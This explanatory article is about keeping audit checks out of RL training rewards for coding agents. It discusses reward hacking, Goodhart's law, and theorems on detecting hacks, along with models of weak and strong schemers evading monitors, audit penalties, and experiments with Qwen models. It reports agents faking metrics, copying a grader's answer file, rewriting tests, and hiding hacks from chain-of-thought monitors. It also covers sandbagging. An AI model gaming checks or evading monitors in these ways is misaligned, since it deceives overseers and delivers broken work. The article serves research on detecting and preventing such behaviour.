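# Keeping Audit Checks Out of the Training Reward

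## What an audit check measures, and what changes when it is rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use this method to train agents, which write code, run commands and edit files over many steps. The developers favour tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a bug fix that tests can confirm.

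A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task during training, including the model's actions and final output. The *training verifier* is the check that determines the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a simple case. For mathematics, the verifier compared the model's final answer with the known one. For competition programming, it ran the model's code against predefined test cases. The reward did not depend on whether the model's reasoning was sound.

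In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team describes how it builds tasks for coding agents from real changes to software projects. Its pipeline splits a merged change into the fix and the accompanying tests, restores the project to its state before the fix, and has the agent repair it. A script then runs the tests, and the pass or fail result is the reward. A valid script must fail on the broken project and pass on the repaired one. Meeting that requirement shows that the tests can distinguish those two versions, but not how they judge the other versions an agent might write.

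### How a score becomes an update

A reward of 1 means little on its own, since on an easy task almost every attempt earns it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, therefore compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. The model produces a group of outputs for each question, 64 in that work and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. The verifier scores all of them, and the algorithm computes for each one an *advantage*:

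advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the tokens of that output more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. To keep the steps small, the algorithm caps the effect of any single update, and a penalty term discourages the model from moving far from an earlier copy of itself. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with other outputs from the same prompt.

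If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all 16 pass, or none does, every reward equals the mean and the task doesn't push the model in any direction. If exactly one passes, it gets +3.87, the largest value possible in a group of 16 with yes/no rewards. So when a task is too hard for honest attempts and one attempt passes by a trick, the algorithm reinforces that trick as strongly as it can.

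### Hacks and blind spots

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, defines a *hack* as a response that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task, regardless of intent. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates deliberate exploitation from unearned passes that result only from a weak verifier. In one of its cases, an agent passed after writing all seven requested tests in a new file, although the rubric required an existing one. The distinction matters for judging a model's character, but it doesn't affect the update, because GRPO gives both kinds of pass the same advantage. This section therefore uses the wider definition.

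The *hack rate* is the share of all rollouts that are hacks, and the *hacked share* is the share of accepted rollouts that are hacks. If a verifier accepts 900 of 1,000 rollouts and 300 of those are hacks, the hack rate is 30% and the hacked share is a third. Moya and colleagues point out that the training objective depends only on the acceptance rate. If further training raises the number of accepted rollouts to 950 and the hacked share to one half, the reward goes up even though the number of correct solutions falls from 600 to 475.

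Hacks tend to cluster where a check has a *blind spot*, a kind of bad work that it systematically accepts. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a task in which the agent's program must compute the layout of web pages. For most page elements, the correct value of one property is "display: block", so a program that always printed this value would earn a lot of credit if the verifier scored each property separately. The benchmark's verifier instead credits an element only if all of its layout values are correct. In another task, the agent must write an interpreter for the programming language Lua, and the tests include programs that must stop with an error. Without those tests, an interpreter that ignored every failed assertion could pass.

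Nobody can list all blind spots in advance, so developers add a second check, called an *audit verifier*, to measure whether rewarded work is good. It is *held out* if its results are not used in the reward. An audit verifier can be a hidden test suite, a grader model, an engineer who reads the code, or a *monitor*. A monitor is a model or classifier that flags suspected misbehaviour in a rollout, sometimes by reading the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action.

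Audit verifiers can miss shortcuts too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes two runs, one in which the audit caught the shortcut and one in which it did not. In the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a classifier. The visible checker tested only whether a report contained three metrics and whether a model file existed. The agent read the checker's code, invented plausible metrics and saved an empty file. The checker accepted this, but a recomputation on hidden data exposed it. In the second run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. It found a file with the grader's precomputed answers and copied them. The hidden recomputation found nothing wrong because the answers were right, and only the record of which files the agent had opened revealed the shortcut.

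A measured hack rate is often a lower bound. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants solutions and test files in a known hidden location, so any recorded access is certain to be a hack. The benchmark counts an agent that cheats any other way as honest, so the paper presents its rates as lower bounds. A check can also overstate the hack rate by rejecting correct work.

### Goodhart's law and the two test suites

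In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, in an article on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The Qwen Team draws the same conclusion for coding agents, arguing that tests, rubrics and reward models are computable stand-ins for what a person wants, and that optimization widens the gap between the two.

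In a hypothetical example, a developer collects 1,000 coding rollouts, and 900 pass the visible tests, which set the reward. Of those 900, 600 also pass a hidden test suite that was not used in training. Judged by the hidden suite, a third of the rollouts that passed the visible tests are hacked.

The developer now adds the hidden suite to the reward and trains the model further, with a rollout earning a 1 only if it passes both suites. Of 1,000 new rollouts, both suites accept the same 880. The measured hacked share has dropped from a third to zero.

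The model could have produced these numbers by learning to write correct code or by learning to write code that merely passes both test suites. Suppose a task asks for a function that reads dates. The old hack stored the answers for the ten dates in the visible tests, and the hidden suite caught it with forty other dates, none of them 29 February. Once the hidden suite counts toward the reward, stored answers no longer earn it, but a function that handles ordinary dates and ignores leap years still passes every test. The model can learn to write such functions without seeing the hidden suite, because its attempts vary and those that happen to pass get a positive advantage. Over many updates, they replace the rest.

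| Rollouts out of 1,000 | Before | After, if the code is now right | After, if part of it only fits both suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible suite accepts | 900 | 880 | 880 |
| Hidden suite accepts, among those | 600 | 880 | 880 |
| Code does what the task asks | 600 | 880 | 580 |

(The bottom row assumes that the hidden suite judged correctly at the start. The 580 is one possible value among many.)

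Running the same two suites more times cannot show which history is true. Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They compare a world in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are hacks, keeping the prompts, verifier, starting model and algorithm the same. The training record, including all responses, verdicts and gradients, has the same distribution in both worlds, so a monitor that uses only this record raises the alarm equally often whether or not there are hacks. The proof assumes that information about correctness comes only from the verifier. To tell the two worlds apart, a monitor needs information about correctness from another source, such as an engineer who knows about leap years.

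So the developer needs a third check that misses different errors. If engineers read 100 of the 880 accepted solutions, chosen at random, they should find nearly all of them right under the first history and about 66 right under the second, give or take about five, which is a large enough gap to see easily. But if the developer then adds the engineers' verdicts to the reward, it again can't tell whether solutions pass because they are right or because the model has learned to produce wrong ones that the engineers accept.

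### Three uses of a check

How far a check loses its value depends on what the developer does with its verdicts.

When the audit scores every rollout, it acts on each update. In the group of 16 with four passes, suppose one pass is a hack that the audit verifier catches. If the audit plays no part in the reward, the hack gets an advantage of +1.73, like the three honest solutions. If a rollout must also pass the audit to earn a reward, the hack earns 0, its advantage falls to −0.48, and the honest solutions rise to +2.08. A *penalty*, which reduces a flagged rollout's reward, shifts the advantages in the same directions. Under *screening*, the developer drops the flagged rollout from the update, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. A hack that the audit misses keeps its full positive advantage in every variant.

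A developer can use the check to decide about a whole model, running it at the end of training and then either releasing the model or discarding it and training another. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives an example. Suppose that one training idea in ten yields an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the aims its developers intended, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones then pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains each model to pass, and the test is easy to circumvent, the post's author expects the chance to stay near the original 10%. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, while the author presents the 10% as a judgement about how training would go. The example also assumes that each attempt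 is fresh and independent. A developer who adjusts the recipe after every failure is already using the test to guide training, though less directly than an optimizer does.

A check can be used only for reporting, so that no update or release depends on its result. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, lists several detectors for reward hacking and marks one "reporting only". That detector counts rollouts in which the agent claims that the tests pass although the visible record contains no passing run. Such a claim does not by itself lead to a verdict of hacking. This use puts the least pressure on the check, but it does not correct the problems the check finds.

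### The dilemma

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the Alignment Forum post, gives a formula that holds for all of these uses. The odds that a model is good after it passes a check are the odds that it was good beforehand, multiplied by the ratio of good models' pass rate to bad models' pass rate. Training on the check can raise the prior odds because some models really do improve, but it tends to lower the ratio because bad models learn to pass too. Which effect is larger depends on the check and the training.

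If the developer with two suites keeps the hidden suite out of the reward, training continues to reinforce 300 rollouts that the developer has good reason to think are wrong. Adding the hidden suite to the reward would stop that reinforcement, but the developer would lose the check it used to find those rollouts.

There are three main answers. The first is to keep the audit verifier out of the reward, so that a pass remains evidence of good work. The second is to train on it, because a stronger check in the reward produces better behaviour than a weak one whose faults the developer already knows. The third is to use the verifier's findings only to repair the task. Thaman did this by removing the agent's access to the grader's answer file, and the same agent then solved the log task honestly.

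## The case for keeping audit checks out of the reward

The best-known form of the first answer is Zvi Mowshowitz's rule, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), that developers should train a model only on its output. They should not train on how the model arrives at that output, or on the technique they use to analyse how it does so. Developers rely on that technique to find out when a model is misbehaving, and he expects a model trained against the technique to learn to defeat it.

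Read literally, the rule forbids training against a monitor that reads the chain of thought but allows training on a hidden test suite, because tests evaluate the output. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, doubts that the rule should make this distinction. He argues that all model training optimizes some proxy for the behaviour developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour and forbid it for a model's internals. Bronson Schoen replied that developers need to keep a detector they haven't trained against. A developer who trains on outputs can still read the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still study the model's internal activations. A developer who trains on the activations and then sees no more bad behaviour may only have made the activations misleading, and has no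 other detector to check.

Schoen's reasoning also applies to hidden tests, since they are detectors that a developer can use up. Two arguments support it, one about what a developer can learn from a check that sets the reward and the other about which models survive training against a check.

### What the training record can reveal

The information argument starts from Moya and colleagues' theorem that the training record cannot reveal hacks. They also prove one theorem about identifying hacks and another about removing them.

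All three use the same setup. A verifier R, fixed during training, gives each response a 1 or a 0. A second function, c, records whether the response is correct. The verifier accepts every correct response but may also accept wrong ones, so c ≤ R. Many labellings c satisfy this inequality, and the verifier alone doesn't determine which is the true one. The record holds everything logged or computed during training, but no other information about correctness.

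The proof for detection (Proposition 4.1) compares two training runs that use the same random draws, one under a labelling without hacks and one under a labelling with some. At the first step, both runs select the same prompt and sample the same response. The verifier doesn't use the labels, so it returns the same reward and both runs make the same update. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two runs leave identical records. Any monitor that uses only the record is therefore wrong in one of the two runs.

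In the date-reading example, the task might call for the ordinary calendar or a simplified one with 365 days in every year. With no test on 29 February, the verdicts are the same in both cases, and the model learns the same function. Logging more of the training doesn't help, because the log doesn't contain any information about which calendar the task calls for.

Proposition 4.2 assumes the developer also knows that hacks exist and wants to find out which accepted responses are hacks. Take any labelling c₁ under which the model produces both correct work and hacks, and define c₂ = R − c₁. Rejected responses keep their 0, and every accepted response switches between right and wrong. Both labellings fit the verifier and both contain hacks. For any given accepted response, the monitor makes the same prediction under both labellings, so it is right under one and wrong under the other. If the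 monitor's answers involve chance, its two error probabilities add up to 1, so under at least one labelling it does no better than a coin flip.

Proposition 4.3 concerns a controller that is meant to reduce hacking without knowing which responses are hacks. It reads the record and adds a correction to each update. The correction is meant to lower p_H, the probability that the model produces a hack, without lowering p_G, the probability that it produces a correct response. Switching the labels as before swaps p_G and p_H. A correction that succeeds under the first labelling therefore lowers the probability of correct work under the second, so no controller can guarantee success under both.

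This last result applies to a common safeguard, the penalty that keeps a model close to an earlier copy of itself. If K is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, their probabilities of a hack can differ by at most √(K/2), which is 0.1 when K = 0.02. The bound limits the size of the change, but the probability can still rise or fall. If training has taught the model to prefer a correct answer over a hack that is also accepted, the penalty pulls it back toward the hack.

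The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every compatible labelling, but Moya and colleagues note that a monitor may still succeed on a particular task. Knowledge of what the task requires can exclude some labellings, and the proofs no longer apply if it excludes the ones they use. An engineer has such knowledge, and a grader model that has learned about calendars from other text may have it too. Dropping the assumption about false rejections doesn't help the developer, because it only adds labellings to those already in dispute.

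### When the audit joins the reward

Moya and colleagues analyse a single verifier, so applying their result to audit checks is an inference, though a short one. If a rollout earns a reward only by passing both the visible tests and the hidden suite, the two together form a single yes-or-no verifier. As long as both suites stay fixed and accept all correct work, this joint verifier meets the assumptions above. Nothing computed from its verdicts can then show whether work that passes both suites is correct. The hidden suite no longer adds information from outside the training record, because its results are now part of that record.

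This doesn't settle the matter by itself, because a held-out suite has the same blind spots. If it contains no leap day, it accepts the faulty date function whether or not its verdict affects the reward. To see what the developer loses, let h be the hacked share among rollouts that pass the visible tests, and ε the fraction of those hacks that the hidden suite wrongly accepts. If the suite accepts all correct work, the share of these rollouts that fail it is

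f = (1 − ε) × h, and so h = f / (1 − ε).

In the earlier example, 900 rollouts passed the visible tests and 300 of them failed the hidden suite, so f is one third. Suppose engineers read a sample of hacks and find that the hidden suite accepts 5% of them, so ε is 5%. The hacked share is then about 35%, or 316 rollouts. As long as the suite stays out of the reward, the developer has some reason to expect ε to stay near 5%, and can track the hacked share during training by watching f.

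Once the hidden suite also sets the reward, every rewarded rollout has passed it, so f is zero among them. Any hack that still earns a reward has passed the suite too, so ε is 1 for those hacks. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, and the developer can no longer estimate the hacked share from the suite's results.

The argument therefore depends on an assumption that the theorems don't prove: that ε stays roughly stable while the check is held out. This assumption can fail if the visible and hidden test suites share blind spots, because training on the visible tests may then favour hacks that also fool the hidden suite.

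*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the premise with two ways of looking for a French speaker. Someone who stops passers-by until one can translate a phrase into French will probably find a French speaker. Bob instead puts up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person who can say a particular sentence in French. The first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money, so Bob learns nothing about who speaks French. Asking for a translation is a good test only when people have no reason to prepare for it.

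The benefit of holding out a check also depends on the check's quality. The same post acknowledges an objection based on a case where only 1% of models are aligned to begin with and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. By Bayes' rule, a model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being aligned, so keeping such a weak check out of the reward preserves little evidence.

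### Hacks need not multiply

The theorems concern what a developer can know. They don't predict that training on a flawed verifier will increase hacking. Moya and colleagues' answer to the separate question of whether it does depends on a condition that sometimes fails.

Their simplest case has one prompt and three possible responses: a correct one, a hack and one that the verifier rejects. The model can adjust the score of each response freely. If p is the total probability of an accepted response, the logarithm of the ratio p_H / p_G changes at the rate

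(1 − p) × (p_H − p_G).

During training, the hack becomes more common relative to the correct response if the model already produces it more often, and less common if the model produces it less often. Each response contributes to the update in proportion to how often the model produces it, so an early difference in frequency tends to grow.

In a real network the responses share parameters, which adds a second effect. The changes that make correct work more likely than rejected work may also favour hacks over correct work, for instance if both use the same skill. They may instead favour correct work over hacks, and if that effect is strong enough, the hacked share shrinks even though the verifier can't distinguish the two. In the paper's simulations of a small decision problem, a model that started with a hacked share of 10% became more correct as its reward rose. With a starting share of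 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell throughout.

These results complicate the case for keeping audit checks out of the reward. A developer who adds a good hidden suite to the reward might cut the hacked share from a third to a few percent. That could put the model in the range where honest work keeps gaining, which would be a real improvement, although the two suites alone couldn't confirm it. Moya and colleagues don't recommend keeping audits out of training, and their proposed remedy uses audit labels to correct the updates.

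### Which models survive the check

The selection argument is that training against a monitor can make the worst outcome more likely, even if the monitor works as intended. The argument doesn't depend on what the developer can measure.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, sets this out in a small model. *Scheming* here means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides the fact from them. Before training against the monitor, the developer doesn't know which of three kinds of model it will end up with:

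- A, an aligned model, which behaves as the developers want and doesn't deceive them
- W, a weak schemer, which the monitor catches at least some of the time
- S, a strong schemer, which evades the monitor

Training penalizes whatever the monitor catches. In the simplest version it works as a perfect filter, removing every weak schemer and leaving the balance between the other two kinds as it was. The chance of a strong schemer then becomes

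P(S after training) = P(S) / (P(A) + P(S)).

With P(A) = 0.3, P(W) = 0.6 and P(S) = 0.1, this is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. The chance of an aligned model also rises, from 0.30 to 0.75. Training makes both outcomes two and a half times as likely because the weak schemers' probability is redistributed between them.

Similarly, within a single GRPO update, removing the reward from a hack the audit caught raises the advantage of every other passing rollout, including any hack the audit missed.

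Defenders of training hope that penalizing detected misbehaviour may not only filter models but also teach them to behave well in general. The post's author represents the effect of training as a factor R, which multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. R is 1 if training only filters, above 1 if it teaches good behaviour that generalizes, and below 1 if it teaches evasion.

The condition for training to be safe in this sense takes two steps to derive. The filter leaves only aligned models and strong schemers, in the ratio R × P(A) to P(S), so

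P(S after training) = P(S) / (R × P(A) + P(S)).

This is no larger than P(S) when the denominator is at least 1. Since P(A) + P(W) + P(S) = 1, that means R × P(A) + P(S) ≥ P(A) + P(W) + P(S). Subtracting P(S) and dividing by P(A) gives

R ≥ 1 + P(W) / P(A).

In the example the right-hand side is 1 + 0.6 / 0.3 = 3.

| | Chance of an aligned model | Chance of a strong schemer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.10 |
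| After training, R = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After training, R = 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After training, R = 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| After training, R = 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After training, R = 6 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Even at R = 2, where training favours aligned models two to one, a strong schemer is more likely than before.

The threshold rises with the number of weak schemers. If one model in ten is a weak schemer and eight in ten are aligned, R must exceed 1.125. If eight in ten are weak schemers and one in ten is aligned, R must exceed 9. So the more often a monitor raises the alarm, the more reason a developer has not to train on it. The post's author admits that this is counterintuitive, since more examples of bad behaviour should teach the intended lesson better, but argues that they also specify in more detail which failures the monitor can detect.

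The relevant quantity is the share of separately trained versions of a model that the monitor flags. In the example, 0.6 means that a developer runs several such versions, perhaps release candidates that it rejected, on situations from real use, and the monitor flags about 60% of the versions. If all the flagged behaviour comes from one version, P(W) is low and training on it may well be fine.

### How far the selection model holds

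Suppose the filter is imperfect and half of the weak schemers survive training. They keep half of their probability, so less is left to redistribute and the threshold falls from 3 to 2. At R = 2, the developer has a 60% chance of an aligned model, a 30% chance of a weak schemer and a 10% chance of a strong one. An imperfect filter therefore puts less selection pressure on the models, but it also removes less of the misbehaviour that training was meant to fix.

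The other inputs are harder to estimate. The monitor flags neither aligned models nor strong schemers, so it can't show how the unflagged 40% divides between them. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* assumes that strong schemers make up less than 10% of models at this level of ability, which puts P(A) at 0.3 or more. If they made up 30%, P(A) would be 0.1 and the threshold would be 7.

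R is the main unknown, and nobody has measured it well. The post's author suggests building several monitors whose errors seem unrelated, training against some and evaluating with the rest, but warns that the result might not carry over to untested situations. The author acknowledges that the framework still requires a guess, now about how well the training will generalize instead of whether to train. The writer of one reply is more doubtful. They think that developers have too few unrelated monitors to make the estimate, and face institutional pressure to declare success once the most obvious warning sign disappears. They advise keeping monitors as far from training as possible.

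The available experiments bear on R only indirectly. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model learned to hide its hacks from a chain-of-thought monitor, as one would expect if R were low. By contrast, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that after training against *probes*, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, newly fitted probes still detected dishonesty almost perfectly. This is evidence against the prediction that such training destroys detection, but measuring R would require counting the models that no available check catches.

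Because R is hard to measure, developers have some reason to hold checks out of training. A developer who trains against one monitor needs another check that wasn't used in training to tell whether the model learned honesty or evasion. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some checks do belong in training, but also that what a developer leaves out determines how well it can measure alignment afterwards. This is a reason to hold out some checks, though not necessarily all of them.

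The model also makes a value judgement that a strong schemer is much worse than a weak one. Training counts as harmful at R = 1 only because of this judgement, since it lowers the chance of getting any schemer from 70% to 25%. If a weak schemer does w times as much harm as a strong one, the expected harm is 0.1 + 0.6w without training and 0.25 with it, so training is worse only when w is below one quarter. A developer that acts on its monitor, and shelves or restricts the models it flags, can plausibly keep w that low. If a developer ignores the alarms, weak and strong schemers do about the same harm, and training is clearly better.

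The exceptions that writers allow mostly follow from this. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* mentions a developer about to hand important decisions to its AI systems, when even a weak schemer could be disastrous and it makes sense to remove as many as possible. *Should you train against the monitor?* says the answer depends on how much safety comes from monitoring and how much from the models' alignment, and favors training against the monitor once monitoring contributes nothing. For a developer that can deploy only one model, it puts the chance that the model should have had such training at about 35%, and calls this not at all a robust opinion.

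In another reply to the scheming-monitor post, the writer questions how far the argument applies beyond scheming. The writer thinks it is reasonable to train on the examples a monitor catches when failures are frequent and each does little damage, as with *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. This is because seeing the same failure again teaches the developer little, and a model without it is more useful for safety research. Many coding hacks are also frequent and minor. When a model hard-codes the answers to ten test dates, the harm is usually a bug that somebody has to fix, and a developer might accept a few more undetected hacks in exchange for removing many detected ones.

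## The case for training on the stronger check

A developer who knows that a rollout is a hack and still gives it the full reward is teaching the model to hack. Keeping an audit verifier out of the reward therefore lets training reinforce the behaviour the audit detects. On this view, the developer should train on the verifier to stop a known harm, even though this means losing it as a measuring instrument.

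*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which that harm is easy to measure. The model must combine several given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It writes the expression in one file, a second file contains the test, and it can edit both. It can therefore pass by changing the target to a value it can reach, or by rewriting the test so that every answer passes. A separate, exact check compares the expression with the original problem. The researchers kept this check out of the reward and used it only for evaluation.

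Of the eight models trained this way, six improved at the real task and two learned to hack. The researchers then trained the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which were hacks. After that, reinforcement learning brought one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, to a hack rate of 96% in the final evaluation. As hacking spread, hacks replaced correct solutions in some models. The held-out check measured this decline accurately but did not change the reward that caused it.

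The six resistant models also limit the argument. A weak verifier may do little damage if the model hasn't found the loophole, so the case for intervening is strongest once an audit finds many hacks.

### Correcting the update with audit labels

Moya and colleagues use audits to find out whether an accepted response is right, which the training record doesn't show. They leave the reward unchanged and add a second term that discourages the hacks the audits have found.

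Let g be the gradient of the acceptance probability p, meaning the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises p fastest. Let h be the gradient of the hack probability p_H. The obvious remedy is to subtract a multiple of h from each update. But correct responses and hacks depend on the same parameters, so a step that makes hacks rarer can make correct work rarer too. The *projected audit correction* first removes the part of h that points along g:

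u = −λ × (h − ((g · h) / (g · g)) × g)

λ sets the strength of the correction. Because u is perpendicular to g, it doesn't change how fast acceptance grows. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so any probability the correction removes from hacks goes to correct responses.

For example, in a model with two parameters where g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.4), ordinary training raises the hack probability at a rate of 0.6 and the probability of correct work at 0.4. Subtracting h would lower the hack probability at a rate of 0.52, but it would also lower the probability of correct work at 0.08. The projected direction, (0, −0.4), lowers the hack probability at a rate of 0.16 and raises the probability of correct work at the same rate. With λ = 5, the combined update lowers the hack probability at a rate of 0.2 and raises the probability of correct work at 1.2. With λ below 3.75, the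 hack probability would still rise, but more slowly than under ordinary training.

In general, if the correction outweighs the pressure toward hacks from the verifier's reward, the hack probability falls and the probability of correct work rises (Theorem 5.1). The theorem assumes that training follows exact gradients and that the audits cover every hack the model might produce. It applies only to the current moment in training, but a further bound limits the hacked share over a period if the correction stays strong enough throughout.

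Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the twelve-digit answer. Every prompt contained a hint, which was a wrong answer with the correct last two digits, so copying it was a hack. After some initial fine-tuning, the model answered 30.5% of test prompts correctly and hacked on 39.1%. Twenty rounds of GRPO raised the verifier's acceptance rate to 99.4% and cut correctness to 2.2%. With the correction and an audit of every accepted response, correctness reached 97.2%.

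When each accepted response had a one-in-four chance of being audited, correctness still reached 95.2%, with an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293. Because the audits were random, no kind of hack was permanently exempt. In a simulation where the researchers fixed in advance which responses they would audit, hacks remained common when coverage was low. The projection mattered less than the audits. Subtracting h without the projection led to 98.4% correctness, but more slowly. After five rounds, 66% of responses were correct, compared with 85% with the projection.

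### What reward a caught hack should receive

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the reward instead. They assume the developer has a strong verifier, such as a full test suite, that costs too much to run on every rollout. The developer must decide which passing rollouts to check and what reward to give a hack that the check catches.

One of the two environments uses programming problems from the website LeetCode. The grader runs the problem's tests unless the model's response defines a function called run_tests, in which case the grader runs that function instead. A model can therefore pass by writing tests that its own faulty code satisfies. The strong verifier is the problem's real test suite. A response earns 3.5 if it passes the grader and 0.5 if it is well-formed but fails.

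Suppose 16 attempts at one problem produce 4 hacks and 12 failures. Without an audit, the mean reward is (4 × 3.5 + 12 × 0.5) / 16 = 1.25. Before division by the standard deviation, each hack has an advantage of +2.25 and each failure has an advantage of −0.75, so the model learns to hack.

The natural correction is to treat a caught hack as a failure and give it 0.5. If the audit catches all four hacks, all 16 rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so training on the group no longer reinforces the hack but doesn't discourage it either. If caught hacks receive −2.5 instead, the mean falls to −0.25. Each hack then has an advantage of −2.25 and each failure has +0.75, which exactly reverses the original advantages.

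Li and colleagues call this the *reflected penalty*. If a pass earns a and a failure earns b, a caught hack earns 2b − a, which is as far below the failure reward as the pass reward is above it. The choice matters most when a group contains no correct solution. In a group with two hacks and two correct solutions, even the failure reward puts the hacks at a disadvantage:

| Reward for each hack | 4 hacks, 12 failures | 2 hacks, 2 correct, 12 failures |
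|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | hacks +2.25, failures −0.75 | hacks +2.25, correct +2.25, failures −0.75 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | all 0 | hacks −0.38, correct +2.63, failures −0.38 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | hacks −2.25, failures +0.75 | hacks −3.00, correct +3.00, failures 0 |

The LeetCode experiments also divided by the standard deviation. In a group containing only hacks and failures, this removes the effect of the penalty's size, so any reward below 0.5 gives the same reversed advantages. Consistent with this, a single run with a penalty of −0.25 also suppressed hacking.

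### Which passes to check first

Li and colleagues check whole groups, starting with those where the fewest attempts passed, and stop once they have checked a fixed share of all passes in the batch.

The order follows from how GRPO computes advantages. In a group of 16, a hack gets an advantage of +3.75 if it is the only pass, +1.68 if it is one of 4 passes, and +0.56 if it is one of 12. (These values are slightly lower than in the earlier examples because Li and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by 15 instead of 16.) If all the passes are hacks, a group with 4 passes and a group with 12 give their hacks the same total advantage, about 6.7, but the first group takes 4 checks to audit and the second takes 12. Problems with few passes are also more likely to be ones the model can't yet solve honestly. In the first five training steps, 55–63% of the checks on low-pass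 groups caught a hack, compared with 44–46% when the groups came in random order.

The paper proves that this order minimizes the total advantage left on hacks in a single update, if a check doesn't become more valuable as the number of passes rises. The proof covers methods that choose whole groups by their pass count and give every caught hack the same reward, but not methods that read the responses and pick out suspicious ones.

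### What happened in training

In the LeetCode experiments, the researchers trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on 16 problems per step, with 16 attempts at each. They started from a point in an unaudited run where 24% of attempts were hacks, and continued for 40 steps. They ran the main comparisons three times with different random seeds.

| Passes checked | Reward for a caught hack | Hack rate in the last ten steps |
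|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% |
| A third, groups in random order | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% |
| A third, single passes at random | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% |
| A third, groups with fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0–0.2% |
| A fifth, groups with fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0.1–0.3% |
| A tenth, groups with fewest passes first | −2.5 | 40.2–45.0% |
| All | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% |
| All | −2.5 | 0% |

Checking the low-pass groups first removed nearly all hacking within about ten steps. It also needed only about half as many checks as random order, because the check budget was a share of the passes, which fell in number as hacking disappeared.

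A budget of one tenth was too small because the rewards for unchecked hacks outweighed the corrections. Raising the penalty to −11.5 at that budget held hacking down for about 15 steps, but it then rose again and reached 45% when training continued. In one run, multiplying the change in the checked groups' advantages by 3.1 suppressed hacking at the same budget. The size of the checks' effect on the update therefore mattered, as well as their number.

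The runs that checked every pass show that a good check can still fail to stop hacking if the reward for a caught hack is badly chosen. A developer who requires a rollout to pass both test suites gives a hack the same reward as an ordinary failure. This failure reward left hack rates of 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% in three runs, while the reflected penalty removed hacking in all three. Targeting the checks didn't help with the failure reward. Checking the eight lowest-pass groups at each step left 46% hacking, about the same as checking eight random groups. With the reflected penalty, checking the eight lowest-pass groups was enough.

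In the second environment, Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B from a starting hack rate of 25%. With enough budget to check 28% of passing answers, checking the groups with the lowest pass rates first reduced the hack rate late in training to 0.08% in one run, while with random order it was 50%. The model trained with low-pass groups checked first also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new problems.

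Li and colleagues also tried the projected audit correction in Countdown-Code, where it failed. Late hacking was 64.8% with the projection and 15.2% without it. The original version made the model collapse within one step, so they adapted it to their optimizer, and the guarantee in Theorem 5.1 doesn't cover the adapted version. They point out that the correction leaves the reward for hacks in place, so every GRPO step still reinforces them. These results come from single runs, but they make the success on the digit task look less general.

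Audits can also hurt a model's performance if the corrections are too noisy. A developer who checks only 28% of passes can raise the penalty for each caught hack so that the average reward matches that of a full audit. In Countdown-Code, this means a penalty of about −5.9 instead of −0.8. Across three runs, this method kept late hacking below 1%, but the models solved new problems at a rate 6 to 12 percentage points lower than models trained with low-pass groups first. A full audit with the ordinary reflected penalty stayed within about two points of the low-pass method. The loss therefore seems to come from large, infrequent penalties rather than from training on the strong check itself.

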